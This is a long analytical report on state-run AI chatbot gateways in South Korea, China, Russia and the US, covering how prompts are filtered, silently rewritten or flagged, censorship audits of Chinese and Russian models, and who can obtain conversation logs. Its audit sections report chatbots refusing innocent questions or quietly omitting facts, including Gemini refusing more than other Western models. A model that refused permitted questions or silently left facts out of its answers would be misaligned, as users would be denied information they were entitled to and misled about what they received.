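Korean officials have said more about who is responsible for logs than about who may read them. In a July opinion column, Democracy at Work found nothing in the bidding documents on whether police can search citizens' conversations, whether intelligence services can see patterns of use, or whether a chatbot must tell users when it withholds something to comply with a content law. The government had not yet chosen the operators, and their terms of service may answer some of these questions.

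The AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, does little to fill the gap. Parliament had already amended it by the time it took effect on 22 January 2026. None of the 46 article headings in the English contents list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) refers to conversation logs, police access or users' records. The Act mainly concerns support for the industry, labelling of AI output, safety and "high-impact" uses. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the high-impact category includes decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service. An "AI for All" agent that decided benefit claims for an agency would probably count as high-impact. It is less clear whether an agent run by KT would count if it only told a pensioner she didn't qualify,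 although she may never apply as a result.

Digital Today reports that the ministry will at first investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, and will wait at least a year before imposing fines. The new services will therefore open during this grace period. Civil-society groups had objected to the Act from the start. APC (2025), a digital rights network, lists weak penalties and inadequate rights and remedies for affected people among the main points of dispute.

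Other laws still apply to the logs despite the gap in the AI Basic Act. South Korea's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act, lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and investigators can seek a court warrant for stored data, as with any other company. But those rules predate a service in which three firms may hold the private questions of much of the population. Democracy at Work wants a legal barrier between the service and the state's surveillance bodies, with an independent auditor, but the government has not proposed such a barrier.

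Under pressure from parliament, the ministry has moved slightly toward letting users see their own records. At an October hearing, the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-kyom asked who would pay if the AI gave someone wrong instructions for claiming the basic pension. Several companies and models may have contributed to the answer, and the user would need a record of it to prove anything. The ministry replied in writing that it would discuss with operators how users could view or obtain the records needed to prove harm, and that it wanted the terms of service to set out how companies handle claims. Kim wants a legal guarantee of access to the records, as 서 (2026) reports in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* ("Government moves to put liability for 'AI for All' harm into terms of service"). A procedure limited to proving harm would also do little for someone who only wants to know what the company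 has kept.

Two proposed laws would go further. In September, twelve lawmakers introduced a bill that would let people demand an explanation or a new review of an AI's judgement, according to *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* ("National Assembly: 'AI Basic Society Act' introduced") (김, 2026). The communications regulator is also preparing a law to protect users of AI services. Experts discussed its outline on 30 November. The law would forbid companies from distorting AI answers for their own or a third party's benefit. It would also require AI agents to keep a record of what they do for a user and stop immediately when told to.

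In the debate that day, described in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* ("Outline of the AI user protection law"; 서, 2026), two speakers made proposals that would require companies to store more. Kim Ha-na, a lawyer, wanted companies to have a duty to preserve conversations and users to have a right to see them, so that the family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could prove its case. Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor, asked for a legal duty to preserve logs for criminal investigations. The difficulty with such protections is that police with a warrant could also obtain logs kept to help bereaved families sue, so it would be a mistake to set the retention period without also setting the conditions of access.

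### China's registered services

China brings citizens' AI use into approved services by controlling which services may be offered to the public. The main rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect in August of that year. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. The rules exempt organisations that use AI internally without offering it to the public.

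In China, as in South Korea, private companies operate the chatbots and compete for users. A person in Shanghai can switch from Alibaba's assistant to DeepSeek's, but every service available to her operates under the same conditions, so switching does not take her outside the state's reach. A company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must warn the person or restrict the account, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. The published Korean rules contain no such duty. Chinese chatbot accounts usually require a mobile number, and the law ties those numbers to real identities.

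On paper, the Chinese rules are fairly protective of users in other respects. Companies may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep prompts that identify someone, and they must respond when a person asks to see, copy or delete their data. Yet these rights against companies offer little protection from the state, because the same regulator registers the service, receives the reports and can inspect the provider. The ministry in Seoul is still negotiating a procedure for such data requests under "AI for All", but Korean users can at least take a dispute to independent courts and to opposition lawmakers.

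The state decides which services can enter the market and can access their stored records, while the companies do the filtering. This is cheaper for the state than running a gateway and leaves companies to handle users' complaints about refusals, but it gives the state less exact control. A ministry operating its own gateway could change a rule for everyone in a minute, while a regulator has to instruct hundreds of companies and check that they comply.

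China's 2023 rules let the regulator call for technical measures against foreign AI services that break Chinese law, and the Great Firewall had begun blocking AI sites some months before the rules took effect. This blocking makes the licensing effective, since the conditions on licensed companies would matter much less if everyone could open ChatGPT.

People who want foreign models can use a VPN or a relay service, an intermediary that resells access from an address the firewall doesn't block. In June 2026 China's state security authorities warned about such services.

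Caution about relays is technically justified, because a relay is in effect a small private gateway whose operator can read users' prompts and may be unknown to them. But the security authorities also have an interest in discouraging relays, which let people use models that no Chinese regulator has assessed. Registered services can read users' prompts too, and they must report to the state.

Running an open-weight model at home avoids both. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest of these models, and people in China can download them from domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, even though the firewall blocks Hugging Face. The larger models need expensive hardware, so this option is available mainly to people with money or technical skill.

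### Russia's legal preference for domestic AI

Russia has taken a different legal route, with a law on AI signed in July 2026 that favours domestic systems. Yandex's assistant Alice and GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sber, are existing general chatbots that users could switch to. Such a preference usually affects ministries, schools and state companies first, because the government can direct their purchasing. It reaches private citizens more slowly, through the tools they are given at work or school.

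Russians' ability to use AI outside the approved services depends more on network restrictions than on the AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, so many people who use ChatGPT or Claude there already rely on VPNs or intermediaries. Restrictions on VPNs therefore also restrict foreign AI, even without a rule about chatbots.

Global Voices has reported that Russia may block foreign AI services outright in 2027, which would turn its legal preference for domestic services into something close to the Chinese system. China blocked foreign chatbots while its domestic industry was still launching, whereas Russia would be blocking them after its citizens had come to depend on them. The attempt to block Telegram suggests that many Russians would look for ways around the block. Sber's ownership may matter as much as any statute for control over conversations, because the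 state already controls the company that holds the records.

### America.gov

The US portal America.gov gives the government more direct control over a much narrower service. The government chooses what information the chatbot draws on, and its contractor, Google, handles the questions and answers. In China and South Korea, companies outside government do both. Americans can go to an agency's website instead of the portal, and they can use any commercial chatbot for everything else.

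The portal's limited subject matter also protects users, who are unlikely to discuss a marriage or a political argument with a service that explains passport renewals. But questions about disability benefits or immigration status can still be sensitive. This will matter more from 2027, when the portal is due to handle forms and renewals and will need to identify users.

South Korea plans to have one assistant handle both personal questions and requests for public services. The same account could hold a person's questions about depression and her application for housing support, although an official assessing the application does not need to see the questions. An operator could keep the two apart with separate logs and a separate login for the public-service agent, but KT plans a single login for 2027.

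## How prompts and answers are filtered or altered

To filter questions and answers, a gateway operator must recognise the content it cares about and decide what to do with it. AI has made recognition much better in the past few years, but the operator's response matters more to the person asking.

### How a filter recognises a prompt

The simplest filter is a list of words. Software compares each prompt with the list and reports any match, which takes very little computing power even for millions of prompts. China's early rules for chatbots relied on such lists. A technical document from February 2024, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a section on the "keyword library" and others on banks of test questions.

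Suppose an operator wants to stop the tenant in the earlier example from getting advice on withholding rent. If it blocks prompts containing "rent strike", it also blocks a student's question about the Glasgow rent strikes of 1915. It misses the tenant's question if she asks what happens when nobody in the building pays until the landlord fixes the boiler. China's firewall made the first kind of mistake when it blocked mentorproject.org, whose name contains "torproject.org".

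A trained classifier handles paraphrase better than a keyword list does. Its developers collect thousands of prompts, people label each one as allowed or forbidden, and the program learns to score new prompts by how closely they resemble the forbidden ones. The operator sets the score at which a prompt is caught, and lowering it catches more forbidden prompts but also more harmless ones. Each new topic needs new labelled examples, so a classifier lags behind events.

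An operator can also use a language model as a judge, sending it each prompt with a rule written in ordinary sentences and asking whether the prompt breaks the rule. A ministry could forbid a new topic by adding a line, without labelling examples or retraining a model. The judge would probably catch the boiler question because it can infer what the tenant wants. This method takes more computing power, since a language model has to process every prompt. An operator covering a large population would probably run the less demanding filters first and send the judge only the doubtful cases.

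A dataset leaked in 2025 shows that someone was preparing language models to filter Chinese online content. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*, the dataset takes up 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 items, including instructions for classifying and ranking sensitive material. Its 38 categories range from culture and sports to contested politics. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a model trained on such instructions would let the state control information more efficiently and in finer detail than keyword filtering and manual review do.

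Nobody has established where the dataset came from, so it doesn't prove that any Chinese agency uses such a system. Its main purpose also seems to be sorting posts about public opinion, not private questions to a chatbot. But an operator could easily adapt the method to a gateway by having the model sort prompts instead of posts.

### What the operator does with a match

Refusal is the most visible response. The operator can refuse before the model has seen the question, or let the model answer and then withhold the result. *Punished for a Prompt*, an article in T-invariant, which covers Russian science, reports that Yandex's assistant, Alice, will most likely say it doesn't know enough to answer when asked about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel caught up in Russia's campaign against "LGBT influence". Indirect questions can draw out the beginning of a real answer, but the output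 filter usually intervenes at the end.

According to T-invariant, Russian developers rely on output filters because they are quick and cheap to change. Developers could instead remove forbidden material from the training data, or have people mark down unwanted answers during later training. But Russia keeps adding names to its lists of "foreign agents" and "undesirable" organisations, and retraining a model to forget a famous book would cost far too much. Output filters also suit gateways best, because a gateway's operator usually can't retrain the models behind it but can check everything they produce.

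The operator could instead send the question to another model, as Anthropic does with blocked requests to Fable 5, but without telling the user.

A gateway operator can add hidden instructions to a user's prompt without changing which model answers it. The operator might tell the model to describe a protest as a riot, or to recommend only official sources on vaccines. Companies that build products on AI models routinely add instructions for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a shopping assistant on topic, so a request that contains them doesn't look suspicious. The user never sees the altered prompt, though the provider receives it and might notice a political instruction.

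A gateway can rewrite an answer after the model has produced it. A second model can delete a paragraph or replace "invasion" with the official term, then smooth the surrounding sentences.

Finally, the operator can deliver the answer unchanged but flag the prompt, and the account it came from, to a person. This can harm the user more than any of the other actions, and she has no sign that it happened.

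### Why a silent rewrite is hard to notice

People who reach a blocked page know they are missing something, even if they blame their connection, and they can try a VPN or ask a friend abroad. A rewritten answer gives them no reason to look further, because it is fluent and seems complete, and they don't already know the answer.

Comparing answers does little to help users detect filtering or alteration. Models word their answers differently each time, so two neighbours who get different replies will not find this suspicious, particularly if the gateway also adapts answers to each person's stored profile.

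*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a man who sent a colleague a WeChat message joking about Xi Jinping's remarks on very long lives, which live microphones had picked up at a military parade. The message stayed on the sender's desktop computer, disappeared from his phone and never reached his colleague. A sender and recipient can discover this sort of censorship by comparing what they see, but a chatbot user has nobody at the other end to ask.

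Outsiders can sometimes see a filter at work because it acts after an answer has been displayed. When Ihor Samokhodskyi's Policy Genome project asked Alice in English whether Ukraine had staged the massacre of civilians at Bucha, Alice gave a factually correct answer and then replaced it with a statement that it couldn't respond (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). Outsiders would not have seen the original answer if the operator had held it briefly before displaying it.

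Auditors can also detect omissions by comparing an answer with the reasoning that some models write out before it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of DeepSeek that looked for material present in the reasoning but missing from the answer. A gateway operator can prevent this comparison by passing on only the answer.

Model updates can also alter answers. The researcher Alex Colville found that DeepSeek's R1 model gave a detailed list of China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, while answers from a version released about four months later were less detailed and supported the official position more firmly. He could compare them because DeepSeek publishes its models for download. If people could reach a model only through a gateway, the operator could replace it, and outsiders would have no copy of the old version to compare with the new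 one.

### China's content standard

China has set pass marks for chatbots in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the registration system for public AI services. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, whose own chatbots must pass the test, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

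The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content. Its main text sets the limits on data sources and risky answers. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the sampling numbers and refusal rates.

| What the company checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data, by random sample | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| At least 4,000 items from each body of training data | 96% acceptable in a manual check, 98% in an automated one |
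| Answers to 1,000 questions, drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses fewer than 5% |

Many of the 31 risks, such as terrorism, obscenity and leaks of personal data, would appear in any company's policy. The largest group, breaches of "core socialist values", is broad. A companion set of test questions, released in 2024 by a Fudan University laboratory and a state standards institute, includes questions in this group about how to plan a peaceful demonstration and how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law.

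The standard tells companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer everything else. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning history would fail the test. Companies therefore have to produce acceptable answers on many delicate subjects. This pushes them towards omission and careful wording, the forms of censorship that users are least likely to notice.

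It is unclear how strictly companies follow these rules. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) points to Chinese developers' rush to release new models, and says that the standards body has often delayed publishing its full texts for months. The standard also lets a service pass even if 100 of its 1,000 test answers contain risky content.

### Tests of Chinese models

With funding from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) studied whether these rules affect how models describe pictures. They collected 160 images on 12 topics likely to trigger censorship, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the 2019 Hong Kong protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Three control groups of 10 to 20 images each covered subjects that were not expected to trigger censorship.

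Researchers asked each model to describe a picture in a few sentences and explain its likely context or significance. They asked in English, in the Simplified Chinese script used on the mainland and in the Traditional script common in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and ran each test three times. They tested Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Baidu's Ernie and DeepSeek, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. They accessed Qwen and GLM through both a Singapore-based provider and an American one.

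Response rates depended heavily on the provider. Qwen, accessed through Alibaba's international cloud service, responded to fewer than 30% of the sensitive images. The error messages referred to inappropriate content in the input or the output, which suggests that Alibaba filters both. GLM, accessed through the Singapore-based service Z.AI, returned blank answers with "sensitive" as the stated reason, and gave no answers about images of the Communist Party leadership or of Uyghur protests.

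When American companies ran the same models, GLM answered almost everything. Qwen answered 98% of prompts in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese, and nearly all its remaining refusals were written replies instead of error messages. Some of Qwen's refusals therefore probably come from its training, and much of the rest from the company running the server. This is the best available evidence of what a gateway could do, because a gateway operator, like Alibaba's cloud service, can make an unchanged model much less informative by putting filters around it.

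Alibaba's filter also blocked some pictures unrelated to China. Qwen answered only 85% of the control prompts through Alibaba, but all of them through the American provider. The control pictures mainly showed protests outside China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020.

The team looked for omissions by counting how often answers used certain words. On the Tiananmen images, the Chinese models avoided "crackdown", "reform" and even "Beijing", and three of the four favoured words about order and unity. Answers also varied with the language of the prompt. When Ernie was shown a photograph of a 2009 Falun Gong protest in London, its answer to an English prompt mentioned the group's persecution, while its answer to a Simplified Chinese prompt told the user to resist cults.

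Qwen's explanation of a graph of infant mortality related to the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to a vast famine, varied with the language of the prompt. Its answer in Simplified Chinese cited famine and medical shortages, while its English answer cited forced collectivisation and unrealistic production quotas and included the statement that the policies had killed millions. The team's software for measuring differences in meaning scored the two answers only 0.08 apart, on a scale where 0 means nearly identical and 1 means no overlap. An auditor who relied on such software would probably miss that the Chinese answer left out the government's responsibility.

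Word counts can't distinguish censorship from ignorance, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's weak results may reflect the small model they tested. The refusals are stronger evidence of censorship, because a model that describes a picture through one server but returns an error through another is evidently able to describe it.

### Russian models and the call for censorship at both ends

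Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They asked each model to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported, and analysed 156,486 answers. They call a refusal, an error message or a stock reply "hard censorship". "Soft censorship" means leaving out something that at least 80% of the models mention about the same person, such as an accusation of war crimes.

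Only 3.3% of all answers were refusals, but Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT refused far more often in Russian than in most other languages, and most often about people born in Russia. The advocacy site Respublica's *Censored AI* puts YandexGPT's refusal rate in Russian at 27%. Many of the Russian refusals were word-for-word identical, which suggests that a separate filter replaces answers with a prepared message. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to Yandex's search page.

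The evidence on soft censorship is much weaker. The panel that defined what an answer should mention was mostly Western, and the team didn't control for length, so models that write short answers can look evasive. Anthropic's Claude, which writes relatively short answers, was among the models with the most omissions.

Policy Genome's January 2026 audit put seven questions about Russian propaganda claims to Alice and five other chatbots. In Russian, Alice refused none of them and endorsed the Kremlin's line in 86% of its answers (six of seven), while in English it refused 86%, according to the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*. Samokhodskyi writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the method isn't meant to prove intent.

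The two studies used different products and questions, so they can't show that Yandex moved from silence to propaganda between them, but Russian officials have asked for such a move. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's assistant avoided questions that ChatGPT would answer. The technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov said at the same time that a child should get only one answer, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, replied that a wrong answer on some subjects could bring criminal liability. He said avoiding an answer was the best the company could do, since a bad one would probably get the product banned.

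In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister of digital development, called for filters on both users' questions and models' answers. "We cannot censor people, they have rights," he said, in the translation in www1.ru's *AI in Russia to be restricted* (2026), but he thought AI should have censorship that prohibits certain questions. A language model has no right of free speech, but his filters would still restrict people, because people write the questions that the input filter would prohibit, and the output filter would limit what they can find out.

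Shoitov's ministry drafted the AI law that Putin signed on 26 July. The law requires a model to pass a state check for conformity with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" before it can gain official status as "sovereign" or "national". The June text of the bill reserved state support and use in critical infrastructure for such models, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The law doesn't list forbidden prompts. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* argues that this vagueness may push developers to make their models refuse or omit more than the law requires, because they can't tell where the limit is.

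GigaChat and Alice already refuse even innocent questions about Putin, but the Kremlin wants to go further. On 2 December 2026 Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told a congress of political consultants that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). He said more than half of Russians who use AI use foreign models.

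### A very good filter and 80 million prompts

Supporters of a national gateway say that its filter could catch the few people who want help with an attack. In an invented example, a country's citizens send 80 million prompts a day through the gateway, of which 800 are illicit. The filter catches 99% of the illicit prompts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, which would be very good error rates for a real filter.

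The filter flags 792 of the 800 illicit prompts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 79,999,200, or about 80,000 prompts. Of the roughly 80,800 flags a day, about 1 in 100 is correct.

The share of correct flags follows from a short formula. If *p* is the proportion of prompts that are illicit, *s* the proportion of those that the filter catches, and *f* the proportion of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, then

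share of flags that are right = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Here *p* is 1 in 100,000, so raising *s* from 99% to 100% would barely increase the share of flags that are right. To make half of them right, the operator would have to cut *f* from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

Checking these flags at two minutes each would take about 2,700 hours a day, or the full working day of some 340 people. If the operator acted on them automatically instead, 99 of every 100 actions would affect someone who had asked nothing illicit. A person who sends ten prompts a day could expect three or four false flags a year. Nurses who ask about overdoses and novelists researching a poisoning scene would get many more.

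A second filter would not solve the problem, because the harmless prompts that the first one wrongly flags are those that look dangerous, and the second would tend to flag them too. If the second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 784 correct flags and 80 false ones would remain, so nine in ten would be right. If it instead wrongly confirmed half of the first filter's false flags, about 40,000 of them would remain, and only 1 flag in 50 would be right.

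Actual error rates can be far higher than 0.1%. Alibaba's service failed to answer 15% of the prompts about foreign protests, and the Chinese standard lets a model refuse almost 5% of the questions it should answer. Both figures are for test prompts chosen to be close to what is censored, so the rates would be lower for everyday prompts.

A much larger share of the filter's flags would be correct if the operator were looking for criticism of the government. If 1% of prompts contained such criticism, the same filter would correctly flag 792,000 critical prompts and mistakenly flag about 79,000 others, so ten flags in eleven would be right. A government could therefore build a gateway to stop terrorism, find that it is bad at identifying a handful of would-be attackers, and still have an effective censorship tool, because the filter can be good at finding people who hold a common opinion.

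### Where AI censorship falls short

Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes in a Carnegie Endowment essay that censors undermine their own systems, because the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its censorship software. People who know the risks keep quiet or use puns, homophones and allusions, which are harder to interpret. Importing posts from X or Facebook helps only partly, because Chinese users write differently there. Platforms therefore still need human reviewers for ambiguous cases, and Law doubts that the cost of policing dissent will fall soon.

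His argument is strongest against classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. A language model used as a judge has broad knowledge of language from its general training and can follow a written rule on a subject with few examples. Existing systems already catch some coded speech. When a user asked Baidu's chatbot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, an allusion to the censored comparison of Xi with Winnie-the-Pooh, the chatbot ended the conversation. Even so, Chinese engineers told Initium Media that their work is like a game of Whac-a-Mole, because users keep inventing new allusions.

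Codes are also less useful with a chatbot than with friends. A coded joke on social media succeeds if other people understand it and the software doesn't. A person who asks a chatbot a question needs the model to understand her, and a judge of similar ability would probably understand her too. Even if her coded question gets through, an output filter can check the answer, which will be in plain words unless she asks for it in code as well. However, an operator that uses a small model as the judge to save money will miss some prompts that the larger model behind the gateway understands.

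New forms of protest can still get past filters at first. Law gives the example of people protesting China's Covid restrictions with blank sheets of paper, which no list of forbidden slogans could have included. A gateway's filter would also let through questions about such a protest until an official noticed it and wrote a rule. But if the filter used a language model, that rule could take effect within minutes.

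### Companies filter too

Commercial chatbots also refuse some questions and soften some answers, so the existence of a filter is not in itself a good argument against a state gateway. In the comparison by Noels and colleagues, Gemini with its default safety settings refused more than any other Western model, most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Ryan and colleagues found that ChatGPT often used cautious language about sensitive images. They suggest that Western companies' moderation may sometimes reflect concern about corporate risk more than a commitment to open debate.

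A gateway's filter differs from a developer's partly because it can prevent people from getting another answer elsewhere. Someone whom Gemini refuses can ask Claude or Grok, whose developers have made different choices, which is why Noels and colleagues want a diverse range of models on the market. A gateway's filter applies to every model behind it, so it can remove a subject from all of them at once, even if some of their developers would have allowed it. If the gateway is compulsory, only a model that people run at home would escape the filter.

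A government also has an interest in what people ask about it. A company usually filters to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or real harm, and an AI company in California has little to lose if a user criticises a mayor in Ohio. Officials who run a state's filter would decide how freely people can ask about them, their colleagues and their budgets, and the state can also prosecute people for their questions.

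Kraynov's explanation of Alice's silence shows that company filters and state filters aren't always separate. Governments can order companies to filter without building filters themselves. In February 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament asked whether the state would require content filters on high-risk AI tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and emphasised practical support for companies.

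A democratic state may in one respect be easier to hold to account than a company. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits censorship by the government but leaves private companies largely free to moderate as they like. If a federal gateway suppressed answers about a lawful protest, an American user could sue on grounds that she wouldn't have against Google, but she would first have to find out that the gateway had done so.

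## What conversation logs reveal and who can obtain them

Filtering happens while the user waits for an answer, but the log remains after the conversation ends. Outsiders can obtain it months or years later, including police officers, opposing lawyers, hackers and whoever buys the company that kept it.

### What an entry holds

A full log entry holds the prompt and the answer, the time, the account, the model that replied, the device's internet (IP) address and the filter's decision. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that Character.AI, an American service where people talk with invented characters, stores every exchange on its servers. The company also links each chat to the user's profile and IP address and, for users it has flagged, to a risk score, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges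 Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Anyone who obtains the chats of flagged users therefore also gets the company's assessment of them, which may be wrong.

Linking an ordinary commercial account to a person can take several steps. An email address needn't contain a real name. A telephone number identifies its owner in countries that require proof of identity to buy a SIM card. An IP address can be traced to a household or office if the internet provider has kept a record of who was using it. An investigator doesn't need these steps on a gateway with a state login, because the account is already linked to the person's legal identity.

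Age checks can have the same effect on services that otherwise allow anonymous use. Canada's proposed online safety law, Bill C-34, would require services that give access to pornography to verify or estimate users' ages, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). Software can estimate age from a face without a name, but a passport check requires one, and the service or its contractor may keep a copy of the passport.

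An operator can also log usage without storing the text of conversations, as the Dutch university did when it recorded only who used which model and at what cost. For a general chatbot, such a record reveals little beyond a person's working hours. It reveals much more if the gateway offers a separate assistant for each public service, because opening the one for disability benefits or debt relief can hint at the user's health or finances.

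### Why removing names does little

A prompt can reveal who wrote it even after an operator deletes all names, telephone numbers and addresses from the logs. For example, this prompt contains none of those details: "I'm the only physics teacher on our island. Since my wife's operation in March I've been drinking before lessons. Do I have to tell the head?" Any pupil at the school could identify the author, and a stranger could do so from the staff page.

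A few unusual facts in a conversation log can identify the user, even when none of them is unique. In a country of 50 million people, a fact that is true of one person in a thousand leaves 50,000 candidates. A second, unrelated fact that is equally rare leaves 50, and a third such fact usually leaves only the user.

Operators often replace each user's name with a number, but the number still links that person's conversations, so identifying details from them can be combined. AOL did this in 2006 when it published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for research. Reporters at The New York Times soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, partly from her searches for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname. Chatbot prompts tend to be longer than search queries and often explain why the person is asking. The reporters had to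 read the searches, whereas a language model could now look for such details in every account.

Logs also describe people who never used the service. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, said that conversations can include an acquaintance's sexual orientation or complaints about relatives, according to Seoul Economic Daily's *Character.AI Bankruptcy Raises Fears Over Chat Records*. Those people can't request deletion of records they don't know about.

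### Courts, police and intelligence agencies

A court can override a company's promise to delete conversations. The New York Times had sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, in case it contained evidence. This included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order exempted business and university accounts, and programmers whose agreements with OpenAI barred it from storing their data. Wang turned down a ChatGPT user who asked to intervene in the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

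In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, so they could see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations had nothing to do with the dispute. The lawyers who read them must keep them confidential, which probably protects users better than removing names does. A similar order against a national gateway could suspend deletion of a whole population's conversations because of an unrelated lawsuit.

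Police can use prompts to identify an account, though they usually start with a suspect and request that person's records. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant for ChatGPT prompts. An undercover federal agent had been chatting with a man suspected of running websites for child sexual abuse material, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account that had sent them.

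OpenAI supplied data, but the agents had already identified the man from details he had let slip, such as the years he had spent in Germany. Although the case was serious and a judge had approved the request, searching prompts would work equally well for finding whoever asked how to organise a strike. A company can search only its own customers' prompts, while a gateway operator could run the same search across every model that the country's citizens use.

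Intelligence agencies can often obtain records with less outside supervision. In the United States, the FBI can demand some subscriber details through a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and often forbids the company to tell the customer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. Because these powers depend on secrecy, the shortage of public cases involving AI logs is a poor guide to how often agencies use them. An agency that wants logs from a company has to send it a demand, which the company can record, count and sometimes contest. If a ministry runs the gateway, the agency may only have to ask another part of the same government.

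### Breaches and transfers abroad

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone else copied it before then.

DeepSeek had also been passing on prompts deliberately. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found in April 2025 that the company had sent prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company linked to TikTok's owner ByteDance, without users' consent. DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the user interface, and it stopped sending the prompts that month. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, but it had no practical way to check what had happened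 to them in China.

A national gateway could prevent this kind of transfer by sending prompts only to approved servers. But it would also gather records now spread across ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and other services into one place, so a single breach would expose far more. If the gateway required a state login, the thief would also know whose records they were.

### Selling the archive

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its assets included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them in the names of minors. In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform. The contract named no parent company or investors.

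Character.AI had told users that it did not sell their personal information for money. American bankruptcy law still allows such a sale if a judge approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed. Lucy Thomson became the ombudsman in this case on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The deal depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users again, and the company's privacy promises were to end at closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

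A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to those terms. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data on without telling users or the court. They wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction by bidding more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are being transferred so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the deal excludes under-18s' accounts. That answers part of the objection, but the exclusion can't cover children who gave a false age. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

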